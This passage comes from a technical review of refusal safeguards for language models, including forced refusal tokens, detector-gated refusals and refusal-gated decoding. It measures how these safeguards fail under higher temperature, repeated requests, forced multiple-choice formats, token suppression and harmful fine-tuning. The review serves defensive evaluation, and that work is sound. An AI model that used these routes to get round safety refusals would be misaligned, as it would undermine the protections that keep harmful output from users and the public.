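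The *Probing* paper's alternative also uses forced words as a test, but in the middle of the reply. At random points, the software appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the text so far and measures the probability that a fine-tuned version of the model assigns to the ending "illegal and unethical". If the probability is high enough, the software stops the reply and sends a fixed refusal message. This stopped 95.1 percent of the jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B and 98.2 percent on Mistral-7B. The forced words never become part of the reply, so the result doesn't depend on how the model would continue a refusal.

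In *Root Defense Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025) also check the reply as the model writes it, but correct it instead of stopping it. They argue that refusing based on a single evaluation makes a model much less helpful.

### A token that announces a refusal

When a model samples its own opening, whether it refuses depends partly on chance. William_S (2023) pointed out in the LessWrong post *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models* that a model with a 99 percent chance of refusing will still sometimes comply. Someone who sent the same request 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

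The post proposes training the model to write a special token before each refusal and hiding that token from the user. The software can then read the token's probability and refuse whenever it exceeds a threshold, without random sampling. William_S also suggested using two tokens with different thresholds. For example, the software might refuse a request for a racist joke if the first token's probability is above 50 percent, and a request for bomb-making instructions if the second token's probability is above 1 percent.

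Jain and colleagues built and tested such a system. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals, with a refuse token at the start of every refusal and a respond token at the start of every other reply. Only one of the five kinds of refusal in their data concerns safety. The others cover cases such as incomplete questions and requests for the model's personal opinions. When the model runs, the software inserts the refuse token if

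P(refuse token | prompt) > T,

where T is a threshold that the operator chooses. If the software computes this probability before it applies the sampling temperature, the decision is the same at every temperature. (Howard and colleagues check the model's greedy reply for a similar purpose.)

The threshold removes randomness from the choice of token but not from the text after it. In one test with ordinary sampling, the refuse token appeared 1,048 times, and a language model judge classified the reply as an answer in 29 of those cases (2.8 percent). Many of these were requests for opinions, where the model said it had none and then summarized what scientists think, which is not really a safety failure. The reverse error was more common. The model refused after 46 of 323 respond tokens (14 percent). Training with the tokens also made the model more consistent. Over five samples per prompt,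 it always refused or always answered on 87 percent of prompts, compared with 81 percent for a model trained without them.

A refusal token can also be used to reduce refusals. When Jain and colleagues prevented the model from producing the refuse token, its refusals of the harmful prompts in XSTest fell from 90.5 to 63.5 percent. William_S had anticipated that anyone with unfiltered access to the model could exploit this, and suggested training the model to refuse some requests even without the token.

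A commenter on the post, eva_, raised the more basic objection that a user can always phrase a request to avoid triggering the trained reaction. The probability of the refuse token may then be too low for any practical threshold to help. Jain and colleagues report no jailbreak tests, so their results don't answer this objection.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models learned to answer health questions with only a refusal token, and the results were similar to those with refusals in prose. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a related measure that needs no special token. It adds up the probabilities of ordinary refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry", at the start of the reply, but someone has to list those openings by hand.

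### Costs on harmless prompts

SafeDecoding, Prefix Guidance and D-STT all interfere with replies to harmless prompts, which are most of what an ordinary chatbot receives. Their designers measured the effect with Just-Eval, in which a language model grades replies to 800 instructions for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth. The table gives the percentage change in the average grade. Gu and colleagues ran the retests.

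| Design | Vicuna, designers' test | Llama-2, designers' test | Vicuna, retest | Llama-2, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | −1.1 | −2.8 | −9.2 | −13.4 |
| Prefix Guidance | −4.2 | +1.2 | −19.8 | −8.0 |
| D-STT | −2.8 | −1.5 | – | – |

Both older designs did much better in their designers' own tests than in the retests. Zhao and colleagues also tested SafeDecoding, and their figures of −5.2 and −6.4 percent lie between the other two sets. Different graders may explain some of this, but the pattern is a reason to treat D-STT's small performance losses with caution until someone other than its designers has measured them. SafeDecoding did even worse in Chiniya and colleagues' comparison, where it refused most of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat.

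Gu and colleagues report Just-Eval grades for D-STT on only two of their five models, but they counted refusals of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts on all five. With D-STT, the share refused rose from 41.2 to 42.4 percent on Llama-2, from 34 to 36 on Vicuna, from 2 to 4 on Qwen2.5, from 9.2 to 11.6 on Llama-3.1 and from 12 to 20.8 on Gemma-2. They describe these rates as comparable to those without a defense. That is fair for Llama-2 and Vicuna, but Gemma-2 refused 22 more of the 250 prompts.

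Longer openings lower answer quality far more. When Gu and colleagues forced the first two tokens of a refusal on Llama-2 instead of one, the Just-Eval grade fell by 11 percent, and with four tokens it fell by 23.5 percent. Four tokens reduced harm by only about 3 percent compared with one, partly because Llama-2 has little harm left to remove. The experiment also shows why D-STT can't use a real refusal such as "I cannot fulfill". It forces the same opening on every prompt, so that opening must still allow an answer. GCD can use a clear refusal because it forces one only on flagged prompts, and Prefix Guidance can because it discards the trial reply.

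Prefix Guidance delays the answer to every harmless question, because the model first writes 50 tokens that the user never sees. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the delay is considerable. Gu and colleagues found that Prefix Guidance increased the average time per token by 21 percent on Vicuna and 17 percent on Llama-2, compared with 6 and 2 percent for D-STT.

With trained refusal tokens, the operator's choice of threshold affects how often the model wrongly refuses. Jain and colleagues tested 379 answerable questions that resemble ones the model should refuse. Their model with a single refusal token wrongly refused 13.3 percent of these under ordinary sampling and 22.8 percent with the threshold at 0.1. With a separate token for each kind of refusal, lowering the threshold to 0.1 for the two kinds that the model most often failed to refuse raised wrong refusals only from 11.6 to 11.9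 percent.

### After the weights change

All four designs depend on how one particular model refuses. None of the papers introducing them tests what happens when a customer later fine-tunes the protected model, so we can only infer from each design what an operator would have to redo.

D-STT needs the least work after retraining. The operator collects 72 new refusals and counts the first tokens again, or keeps the old counts. Collecting refusals could be difficult if the retrained model hardly ever refuses, because the procedure has the model try again until GPT-4 accepts the reply. It would be more serious if the model had learned to follow "I" with "can help with that", because the forced "I" would appear as reliably as before but do little good.

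SafeDecoding would normally need a new expert. *TrajGuard* (2026) criticizes methods of this type for needing a lot of data and computation, but SafeDecoding's expert needs only 72 examples and a minute of training. Getting refusals from a model that doesn't refuse is harder. For Dolphin, Xu and colleagues had to write special instructions telling the model to reject requests.

An operator might also be able to keep the old expert after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues trained a "universal" expert on refusals from several models, and it protected Vicuna, Llama-2 and Guanaco about as well as the experts they had made for each. All three models belong to the Llama family, and a customer's fine-tuned copy would likewise belong to the same family as its original. But if fine-tuning has changed how the model phrases its replies, the copy and the old expert may share few sensible candidates for the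 first token.

Prefix Guidance requires a new search for the best opening, with 100 trial replies for each candidate. Its classifier reads only text, so fine-tuning the chat model doesn't change the classifier. But the classifier identifies harmful requests by the moral or legal objection in the model's reply. A model that had lost its safety training might continue "I'm sorry, but I cannot" with an invented excuse, as Vicuna does for fitness topics. The classifier would then classify the request as harmless, and the software would remove the forced refusal and let the model answer.

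Trained refusal tokens are the most vulnerable to fine-tuning because a model learns their meaning only through training. Fine-tuning on data without the tokens could make the model less likely to produce the refuse token after a harmful request, and less likely to actually refuse after producing it. The operator would have to add both tokens to the customer's data, include some refusals, and choose the threshold again. This last step is quick because the model has to compute only the first token's probabilities for each test prompt.

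## Refusals under higher temperature and other sampling methods

Developers can change how the sampler picks tokens without retraining the model, and some services let users do it too. Chiniya and colleagues claim that such changes cannot undo a refusal that begins with preset tokens. This is true of the preset tokens, as the first section explained, and of the detector, whose scores depend on the prompt and the model's weights but not on sampled text. Apart from rounding, the same prompt gets the same score at every temperature, and a flagged prompt always gets the same opening.

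A change in sampling can change the result of a detector that reads sampled text. Prefix Guidance classifies a trial reply that the model has just written, and Anthropic's reply classifiers read the reply itself. Even a detector that reads only prompts may be given sampled text in a long conversation, because the prompt then includes the model's earlier replies.

The sampler picks every token after the preset ones. A change in temperature therefore does not affect r in the formula for total harm, but it can change both h and q.

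### How temperature affects a refusal already under way

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that after the preset words the model has only two options: it can continue the refusal or turn to compliance with something like "but here is how". Suppose also that the logit for continuing is 6 higher than the logit for turning. The probability of a turn is then

P(turn) = 1 / (1 + e^(6/T)).

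| Temperature | Chance of a turn in one draw (%) | Chance of at least one turn in ten independent draws (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 17 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 38 |

Only the temperature changes from row to row, and doubling it makes a turn 19 times as likely. The ten draws could be ten replies to the same prompt, or ten places in one reply where a turn is possible. If every turn led to harm, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would add about 3 percentage points to total harm through single draws alone, given GCD's recall of 0.727 on ToxicChat.

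Truncation can cancel this effect. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would remove the turn at any temperature below about 2.6, because below that temperature the turn has less than a tenth of the leading option's probability. But truncation also makes high temperatures more dangerous by keeping the text readable. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with its standard setting, top-p of 0.9, their software classified 70.5 percent of the replies as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and almost all of them at temperature 2. Such gibberish contains no usable instructions. The model wrote coherent, and therefore potentially harmful, text at these temperatures only after they switched to a stricter truncation method.

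*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing settings such as temperature was enough to make safety-trained models give many more harmful answers.

### Returning the model's own greedy refusal

A model's greedy reply doesn't depend on the temperature setting. Howard and colleagues use this in refusal-gated decoding, which gives the user the greedy reply if it is a refusal and a high-temperature reply otherwise.

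The software first has the model begin a greedy reply and, after each token, compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. The check continues while the text could still become one of them, as "I" could become "I cannot". Once a match is impossible, as with "Here", the software discards the text and samples a new reply from the original prompt at the chosen temperature. If the text does match a refusal opening, the model finishes the refusal greedily and the user receives all of it. The discarded tokens don't affect the new reply, so answers to prompts that don't trigger a greedy refusal have exactly the same distribution as without the check.

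The list combines openings from an existing benchmark, some the researchers wrote by hand, and between 2 and 20 they learned for each model. They included a learned opening only if it signaled a refusal at least 98 percent of the time.

Howard and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 2,650 prompts, 1,300 of which the models should refuse. They drew ten replies to each prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, and three guard models voted on whether each reply was a refusal. At temperature 2, ordinary sampling kept an average of 91.9 percent of the refusals the models gave under greedy decoding, and refusal-gated decoding kept 98.3 percent. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, had the worst result under ordinary sampling, 84.0 percent on one of the three sets of prompts, which refusal-gated decoding raised to 96.1 percent.

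Some of the refusals lost under ordinary sampling were replaced by incoherent text, which is useless to anyone. The table therefore counts only coherent replies that don't refuse. It shows the percentage of prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding but that got at least one such reply in ten.

| Model | Ordinary sampling, T = 1 | Ordinary sampling, T = 2 | Refusal-gated decoding, T = 2 |
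|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 25.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 28.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5 | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9 | 38.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 15.6 | 2.0 |

At temperature 1, an ordinary setting, two of the models failed at least once to refuse one in six of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. The true figures may be slightly higher in every column, because the guard models used to label the replies seem to overcount refusals. When three of the researchers labeled 50 replies themselves, the guard models agreed with the majority on 45 and labeled the other five as refusals when the majority did not.

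A refusal is lost only if the check misses it and the model then samples something other than a refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B, the check missed 20.3 percent of greedy refusals, but the model still refused about four fifths of those prompts when it sampled, so only 4.3 percent of refusals were lost. On Llama-3.1-8B, the check missed 2.5 percent, and the model did not refuse 40 percent of those prompts when it sampled, so 1.1 percent of refusals were lost.

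Most of the missed refusals don't begin with the usual words. Of 715 across the seven models, 263 began by deflecting, as in "I'm here to provide factual information", and 188 by objecting to the request or its premise. Another 181 refused outright in words that were not on the list, such as "No, I cannot". Only 60 began as if the model were going to comply, and 31 of these went on to decline explicitly. Adding "I can help" to the list wouldn't solve the problem with these 60, since ordinary answers begin the same way.

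The check adds little delay. On prompts that the model answers, it used an average of 1.4 to 3.1 extra tokens and increased the median waiting time by 2.2 to 4.3 percent. Writing a full greedy reply first would nearly double the waiting time. A faster variant skips the check when a small classifier, which reads the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, predicts the result with high confidence. This reduced the delay to at most 0.5 percent. For six of the models, that figure excludes the classifier's computation because the researchers computed the activations in advance. On Llama, where they included it, the delay was still only 0.2 percent.

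Guard models can also preserve refusals by sending every flagged prompt to greedy decoding. Two of the detectors that Howard and colleagues compared preserved about as many refusals as refusal-gated decoding. On one set of prompts, however, they prevented high-temperature sampling for up to 77 percent of the requests that the model would have answered, compared with less than 2 percent for refusal-gated decoding.

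### Whole refusals and forced openings

In refusal-gated decoding, the sampler has no influence on a refusal that the check has caught, whereas with preset tokens, sampling still produces everything after the first few words. Howard and colleagues nevertheless claim less for their method than the Amazon paper does for GCD. They call their result "empirical rather than a formal guarantee" because it depends on the list of openings, on the greedy check producing the same text each time, and on the guard models that scored the replies.

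Their method is also limited to refusals that the model would have given anyway. If a jailbreak gets the model to answer under greedy decoding, the check finds no refusal and the software samples an answer. Preset tokens, by contrast, can make a model start to refuse a request that it would otherwise have answered, provided that the detector flags the request.

An operator could combine the two by forcing the opening on flagged prompts and having the model write the rest greedily. Then q would be the same whatever temperature the user chose. A greedy continuation can also turn harmful, so q wouldn't be zero, but the operator could measure it once.

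Howard and colleagues ran the nearest existing test of a forced opening at high temperature as a side experiment. They used SafeDecoding to choose Llama-3.1-8B's first two tokens without randomness, then let the model sample the rest as usual. The table shows the percentage of refusals under greedy decoding that remained refusals in this test, for two sets of prompts.

| Method | XSTest, T = 1 | XSTest, T = 2 | WildJailbreak, T = 1 | WildJailbreak, T = 2 |
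|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 99.1 | 92.4 | 98.5 | 92.1 |
| SafeDecoding | 98.2 | 98.0 | 99.4 | 98.6 |

Under ordinary sampling, the higher temperature lowered Llama's refusal rate by between 6 and 7 percentage points. When the first two tokens were controlled, the drop was less than one point. So Llama seems to lose most of these refusals at the very start of the response, the part that preset tokens protect.

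Qwen2.5-7B's own refusals fit this. On prompts it refused under greedy decoding, 43 percent of its replies at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, though many of those replies still refused in less standard words. On the harmful prompts in this set, refusals with a standard opening fell from 72.5 percent of replies at temperature 1 to 47.3 percent at temperature 2, while coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3 to 6.2 percent.

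These results are favorable to the Amazon claim, but they come from easy cases. The model refuses all of these prompts on its own, so the forced opening matched what it already tended to write. The prompts taken from WildJailbreak were plain requests with no jailbreaks. SafeDecoding also made the model refuse much more in general, and it answered only 34 percent of the harmless prompts in a third set, JailbreakBench, compared with 86 percent under refusal-gated decoding. The guard models scored whether the model refused, so these results don't measure whether its responses were harmful.

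Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to force a refusal opening on prompts the model would otherwise answer, vary the temperature, and grade the continuations for harm. Qi and colleagues graded harm after forced openings, but only at temperature 0.9 with top-p of 0.6. That top-p is strict enough to remove the turn in the two-option example at any temperature below about 15, because until then the refusal alone has more than 60 percent of the probability. The harmful replies in their experiment, up to 16.4 percent on base Llama, must therefore have come mostly from points where turning was fairly likely. A looser setting would also allow unlikely turns, so q would probably be higher.

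### Asking the same question again

A user who gets a refusal can send the same request again. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 plain harmful requests and sampled five replies to each request at each of four temperatures. A language model classified each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose five replies did not all receive the same label.

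| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Part of the variation at temperature 0 comes from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to the same text. Outcomes varied more at higher temperatures, but the replies weren't more helpful on average. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent of replies, perhaps because less coherent text is less likely to address the request. Higher temperatures did increase the chance that someone who kept trying would get a different outcome. Outcomes varied most for requests where it is least clear that the model should refuse, such as reproducing copyrighted text, and least for the 15 requests about self-harm.

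For Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1, Larsen found changes in refusal behavior on 23.6 percent of requests in five draws, while Howard and colleagues found them on 3.2 percent in ten. Different definitions explain much of the gap. Howard and colleagues started from prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding and counted only coherent non-refusals, whereas Larsen also counted changes from refusal to partial help. Howard and colleagues also truncated the sampling distribution to remove unlikely tokens.

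With preset tokens, a repeated request gets the same flag and opening each time, but a new continuation. When Qi and colleagues forced an opening on base Llama, the lowest rate of harmful replies they found was 2.1 percent. If each reply independently had that chance of being harmful, ten attempts would produce at least one harmful reply 19 percent of the time.

Repeated sampling probably produces failures on fewer prompts than an even spread would imply, because failures cluster on certain prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 2, about 6 percent of replies to harmful prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding were coherent non-refusals. If these had been spread evenly, 47 percent of prompts would have had at least one in ten draws. Howard and colleagues found 25 percent on nearly the same prompts. Each further attempt is therefore less likely to succeed on most prompts than the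 average suggests, but more likely on borderline ones.

Repeating a request gains the user nothing if the refusal is a fixed message, and almost nothing if the continuation is decoded greedily.

### Beam search

The claim that a forced refusal holds under any decoding strategy must also cover beam search, which keeps several partial replies at once, extends each, and retains those with the highest total probability. All the candidates begin with the preset tokens, so beam search doesn't make the opening any less certain.

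Beam search can produce a different continuation from greedy decoding. Suppose that after the opening, a word that continues the refusal has a probability of 60 percent and a word that turns away from it has 40 percent. Greedy decoding continues the refusal. But a refusal can go on in many ways, so its most likely next word may have a probability of only 30 percent, while the other word may lead into a predictable set of instructions whose next word has 90 percent. The combined probabilities of the two words are then 18 percent for the refusal and 36 percent for the instructions, so a beam search that keeps two candidates ranks the instructions higher.

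With a lead of 6 logits, as in the earlier example, beam search could choose the turn over the refusal only if the turn's continuation were more than 400 times as probable as the refusal's, so beam search is a danger mainly where the refusal's lead is already small. It also tends to favor short replies, which should help refusals, unless the software corrects for length. In their main results, Chiniya and colleagues compare only greedy decoding, top-k and top-p, all without their guard, so they offer no data on beam search.

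### Replies restricted to a format

Many programs need replies in a fixed format such as JSON. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that software enforces the format by turning it into rules for which tokens may come next and setting the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. The softmax then gives the excluded tokens a probability of exactly zero. This is more drastic than any temperature setting. If the format requires a brace at the start, the model cannot begin with "Sorry", even if it would otherwise almost certainly refuse.

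Preset refusal tokens conflict with a restriction that requires output in a fixed format, such as JSON. If the format applies to the whole reply, the refusal opening is invalid, and the software has to drop either the opening or the format. If the format applies only to what the model generates, the result may be worse, because the software writes "Sorry, I can't" and the model must then produce a complete JSON object with the fields the user asked for. The model could still put a refusal into a free-text field, but not into one that accepts only a number or a choice from a list.

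Asking for a particular answer format can weaken refusals even when the software blocks no tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used 3,668 questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security, with and without multiple-choice options. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open questions, and Qwen3-8B refused far fewer. When the prompt asked for a letter, the most probable next token was almost always a letter, even on questions that Llama usually refused in open form. The models also chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on the ones they never refused, so they were using knowledge they had declined to state. Choosing a letter is much less harmful than writing instructions, but someone could collect information that way one question at a time.

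The researchers traced the cause to the instruction to answer with a letter. In Llama, the correct letter became probable in layers 15 to 18 of 32, while the first word of a refusal never gained much probability. When they disabled the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that most promoted the answer letters, the average probability of a refusal word rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. This supports their explanation that choosing a letter competes with refusing, although a refusal remained unlikely. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

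Related evidence comes from models that choose which outside tool to call, if any. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) restricted three small Qwen3 models to a list of ten tool names plus "None". Compared with unrestricted replies, correct choice of a tool improved, but correct use of "None" fell in four of six tests, by up to 29.5 percentage points. The requests were ordinary, not dangerous, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety refusals. In either case, a list without "None" would have made declining impossible.

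The large providers solve the problem by letting a refusal break the format. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs*, a safety refusal takes precedence over the requested format, and the developer's program can detect it from a special code. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes a separate field for refusals, which the program can check before it reads the data. An operator who presets refusal tokens on a self-hosted model has to build an equivalent. The simplest is to switch off the format for flagged prompts and send a fixed message.

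### Small numerical differences between runs

Even at temperature 0, the rounding differences described in the first section can change a reply. They matter only when two candidate tokens are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also notes. They couldn't reverse a lead of 6 logits, but some refusals have a much smaller lead.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measures how often a change in how a server batches requests turns a refusal into an answer or the reverse. In tests on three small models, automatic scoring suggested a rate of 0.51 percent of safety prompts. Manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 suspected cases, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16 percent. Many of the other cases were refusals in different words. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to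 2.39 percent, and changes from answering to refusing were about twice as common as changes from refusing to answering. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the unstable cases, 22 changed again with standard software, and none changed with routines that give the same result for any batch size.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated greedy runs on encoded prompts and found that only 12 to 58 percent of the replies were identical and that 1.0 to 4.3 percent of the refusal verdicts changed. Almost as many verdicts changed to refusal as changed away from it, so an overall refusal rate can look stable even when the same request is refused in one run and not in another.

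Even with repeatable routines, a change in precision can change a model's output. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), these routines produced identical text on all 3,380 test items when runs differed only in batching and mathematically exact speedups. Storing the model's intermediate results as 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, still changed more than half of the texts and 3.9 percent of the graded answers. The items tested correctness, not refusal, but a refusal rate measured at one precision may also not hold at another.

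Refusal-gated decoding depends on the greedy check producing the same refusal each time. In 23 of the 715 missed refusals that Howard and colleagues examined, the check produced a different opening from the earlier greedy run. Preset tokens don't have this problem, since the software copies them from a list. But the model still computes the continuation with rounded numbers, and differences often appear late in a reply. In one demonstration by Verma, processing a prompt in a batch of eight changed the greedy text only from the 58th token onward, well past any preset opening. GCD's detector computes its gradient scores with the same kind of arithmetic, so a prompt with a score very close to the threshold could be flagged on one run and answered on the next.

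## Forced refusals after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model that GCD protects doesn't change the preset words, as long as the model still runs on the operator's software. (Anyone who downloads the weights and runs them with other software gets no preset words.) But fine-tuning can change q, h and r, the three terms in the formula for total harm. It can change r because the detector uses the model's own weights.

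### What happens to the first words

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two weight updates and to 87.9 percent after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens, because a safety-trained model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, which makes the loss and its gradient largest there.

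Harmless data can have a similar effect. Llama-2 has learned to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in a typical customer's dataset start directly with the answer. This mismatch also produces large gradients at the first few positions, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates disturb the refusal openings too. When they trained the model to write database queries, harmful replies rose to 13.6 percent after ten updates and only to 14.9 percent after more than 600. The corresponding figures for chat summaries were 22.1 and 25.5 percent. Most of the increase therefore came at the start of training, when the gradients on the first tokens were largest.

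In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how two kinds of harmful fine-tuning changed the logits of individual words in the same model. The explicit harmful attack uses openly harmful material, while the identity-shifting attack gives the model a new persona. The logits of common refusal openings such as "Sorry" fell by an average of 7.0 after the explicit attack and 3.9 after the identity shift, while those of words that open an answer, such as "Here", rose by 4.1 and 3.9 respectively. On these averages, the odds of a typical refusal word against a typical answering word fell by a factor of about 66,000 (e^11.1) after the explicit attack and about 2,400 (e^7.8) after the identity shift.

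*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports the same drop in five models asked for harmful code. The combined probability of a set of refusal openings ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across the models before harmful tuning, and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards.

The best argument for the Amazon claim is that preset tokens replace the part of the reply that fine-tuning damages most. If fine-tuning did not change the rest of the model's behavior, a forced opening would restore the old refusals. Qi and colleagues found much smaller changes at later tokens, but they compared the original and tuned models on the tuned model's own replies, most of which were harmful answers. The original model already predicted the later words of a harmful answer much as a base model does, so tuning had little to change there. These measurements therefore don't show how a tuned model continues a refusal, which matters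 only if the detector still flags the prompt.

### Whether the detector still works

GCD's reference gradients, choice of safety-critical slices and two thresholds all come from one set of weights. Chiniya and colleagues don't explain what an operator should do with them after fine-tuning. If the operator keeps the old references, the software compares gradients from two different models. Recomputing the references takes only 40 gradients, two for each of the 20 templates, but the old thresholds may no longer suit the new scores. Heavy tuning may also weaken the signal GCD detects, since this kind of detector depends on safety training.

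Detectors that read a model's internal activations have a better chance, depending on where they read them. Leong and colleagues built a linear probe for each of Llama-2's 32 layers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe's direction is

d = average activation for harmful prompts − average activation for harmless prompts,

and a prompt with activation x gets the score σ(d·x). They fitted the probes on the original model and applied them unchanged to the tuned ones. In layers 14 to 16, the probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts well after both kinds of tuning. After the identity shift, the results for all layers closely matched the original model's. After the explicit attack, accuracy fell sharply beyond layer 19.

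So the tuned models still distinguished harmful requests internally but no longer acted on the difference. Leong and colleagues suggest using the middle-layer probes as detectors for tuned models. Their result doesn't show that gradients would work as well. GCD's gradient slices can come from any layer, and those in the upper layers may have lost much of their signal.

A probe can also lose accuracy because the harmful direction moves. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, harmful fine-tuning rotated this direction by an average of 54.4 degrees. A probe trained before fine-tuning measures only the part of the signal that still lies along the old direction, which is 58 percent of its full strength (the cosine of 54.4 degrees). With the paper's proposed training defense, the rotation was 20.4 degrees, which leaves 94 percent.

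*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes such detectors as tied to the internal geometry of one version of a model, and notes that most studies test them only on the version they were built for. But not every update causes trouble. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares probe scores on the same prompts before and after an update, at a fixed threshold. Between the base model Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the false positive rate changed by less than a factor of two. In earlier work on the same two models, Das and Fioretto found that old probes lost accuracy at most layers. They advise retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after model updates.

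Resetting the threshold helps only if the detector still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the invented example below, scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Recall and false positive rates are percentages.

| Situation | Harmless average | Harmful average | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
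| Before tuning | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 93 | 7 |
| All scores fall by 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 69 | 1 |
| Same scores, new threshold | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 93 | 7 |
| Only harmful scores fall | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50 | 7 |
| Same scores, new threshold | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 93 | 50 |

If fine-tuning lowers all the detector's scores by the same amount, a new threshold restores the detector completely. If it moves the scores of harmful and harmless prompts closer together, a new threshold can restore recall only by flagging half of all harmless prompts, so the operator has to refit the detector. Refitting may well succeed, because fine-tuning often leaves the information about harmfulness in the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to lower a probe's harmfulness score. In one of its examples, the model's reply was harmless, but a newly fitted probe still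 gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

Recalibration also takes more prompts than GCD's 20 templates provide. Even if the detector flagged all ten harmful templates after a tuning run, its true recall could be as low as 74 percent at 95 percent confidence. To show that recall is at least 95 percent with the same confidence, the detector would have to catch all of 59 new harmful prompts. It is simpler to run the detector on an unchanged copy of the original model, so that fine-tuning can't affect its scores, but this requires memory for a second model.

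### Continuing a refusal after harmful tuning

Leong and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether a forced refusal holds. They had the original Llama-2-7B-Chat write five refusals to each of about 55 harmful prompts. They cut the refusals off at various lengths and gave these openings to the two tuned models to continue. Llama Guard 2 classified each continuation as safe or unsafe.

They report the results as a normalized unsafe rate,

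NUR(k) = U(k) / U(0),

where U(k) is the share of unsafe replies after k forced tokens and U(0) is the share with no forced opening. A value of 1 means that the opening made no difference, and 0 means that it prevented every unsafe reply. Even with 50 forced tokens, the rate stayed at around 50 percent. A 50-token refusal is two or three full sentences, far more than GCD inserts. The identity-shifted model generally did worse than the other, and adding Llama-2's standard safety instructions to the prompt helped only a little.

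The normalized rate is not q, because it leaves out how often the model would have given an unsafe reply anyway. Converting it requires a value for U(0). In a separate test on a similar set of prompts, GPT-4 gave about 75 percent of the tuned models' replies the highest grade for harm. If U(0) is also 0.75, then

q = 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

The true figure may be higher, since Llama Guard also counts less severe content as unsafe. With U(0) at 0.9, q would be 0.45.

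With q this high, continuations after the forced opening cause more harm than missed prompts, the reverse of the earlier estimates. Suppose that the detector keeps GCD's recall on ToxicChat, 0.727, and that the tuned model gives harmful replies to 75 percent of the prompts it misses. The missed prompts then add 20.5 percentage points to the rate of harmful replies and the continuations add 27.3, for a total of about 48 percent. The rate would be 75 percent with no safeguard and 20.5 percent with a fixed refusal message, so the forced opening achieves only half the reduction that a fixed message would.

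These tuned models were also worse at continuing a refusal than models with no safety training. When Qi and colleagues forced refusal openings on base Llama-2, harmful replies fell to between 3 and 24 percent of their normal rate, depending on the wording. The comparison is rough because the tests used different judges, but the gap is wide even though Qi and colleagues used much shorter openings. A plausible explanation is that harmful tuning both erases safety training and teaches the model to answer harmful requests, and that this tendency persists after a refusal has begun.

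How well forced refusals work after fine-tuning depends heavily on what the tuning taught the model. *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that, with a perfect detector, forced refusals kept the rate of harmful responses between 3 and 14 percent in some tuned models, but the rate was still 29 to 74 percent in models that had learned to continue past a refusal. In the worst of these cases, the preset refusal appears every time but prevents almost no harmful responses.

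No published study seems to have forced refusal openings on a fine-tuned model released in 2026. Recent work measures whether tuned models still refuse without a forced opening. An operator of a current model therefore has no published value of q to use and has to measure it after each tuning run.

### Agents tuned on ordinary tasks

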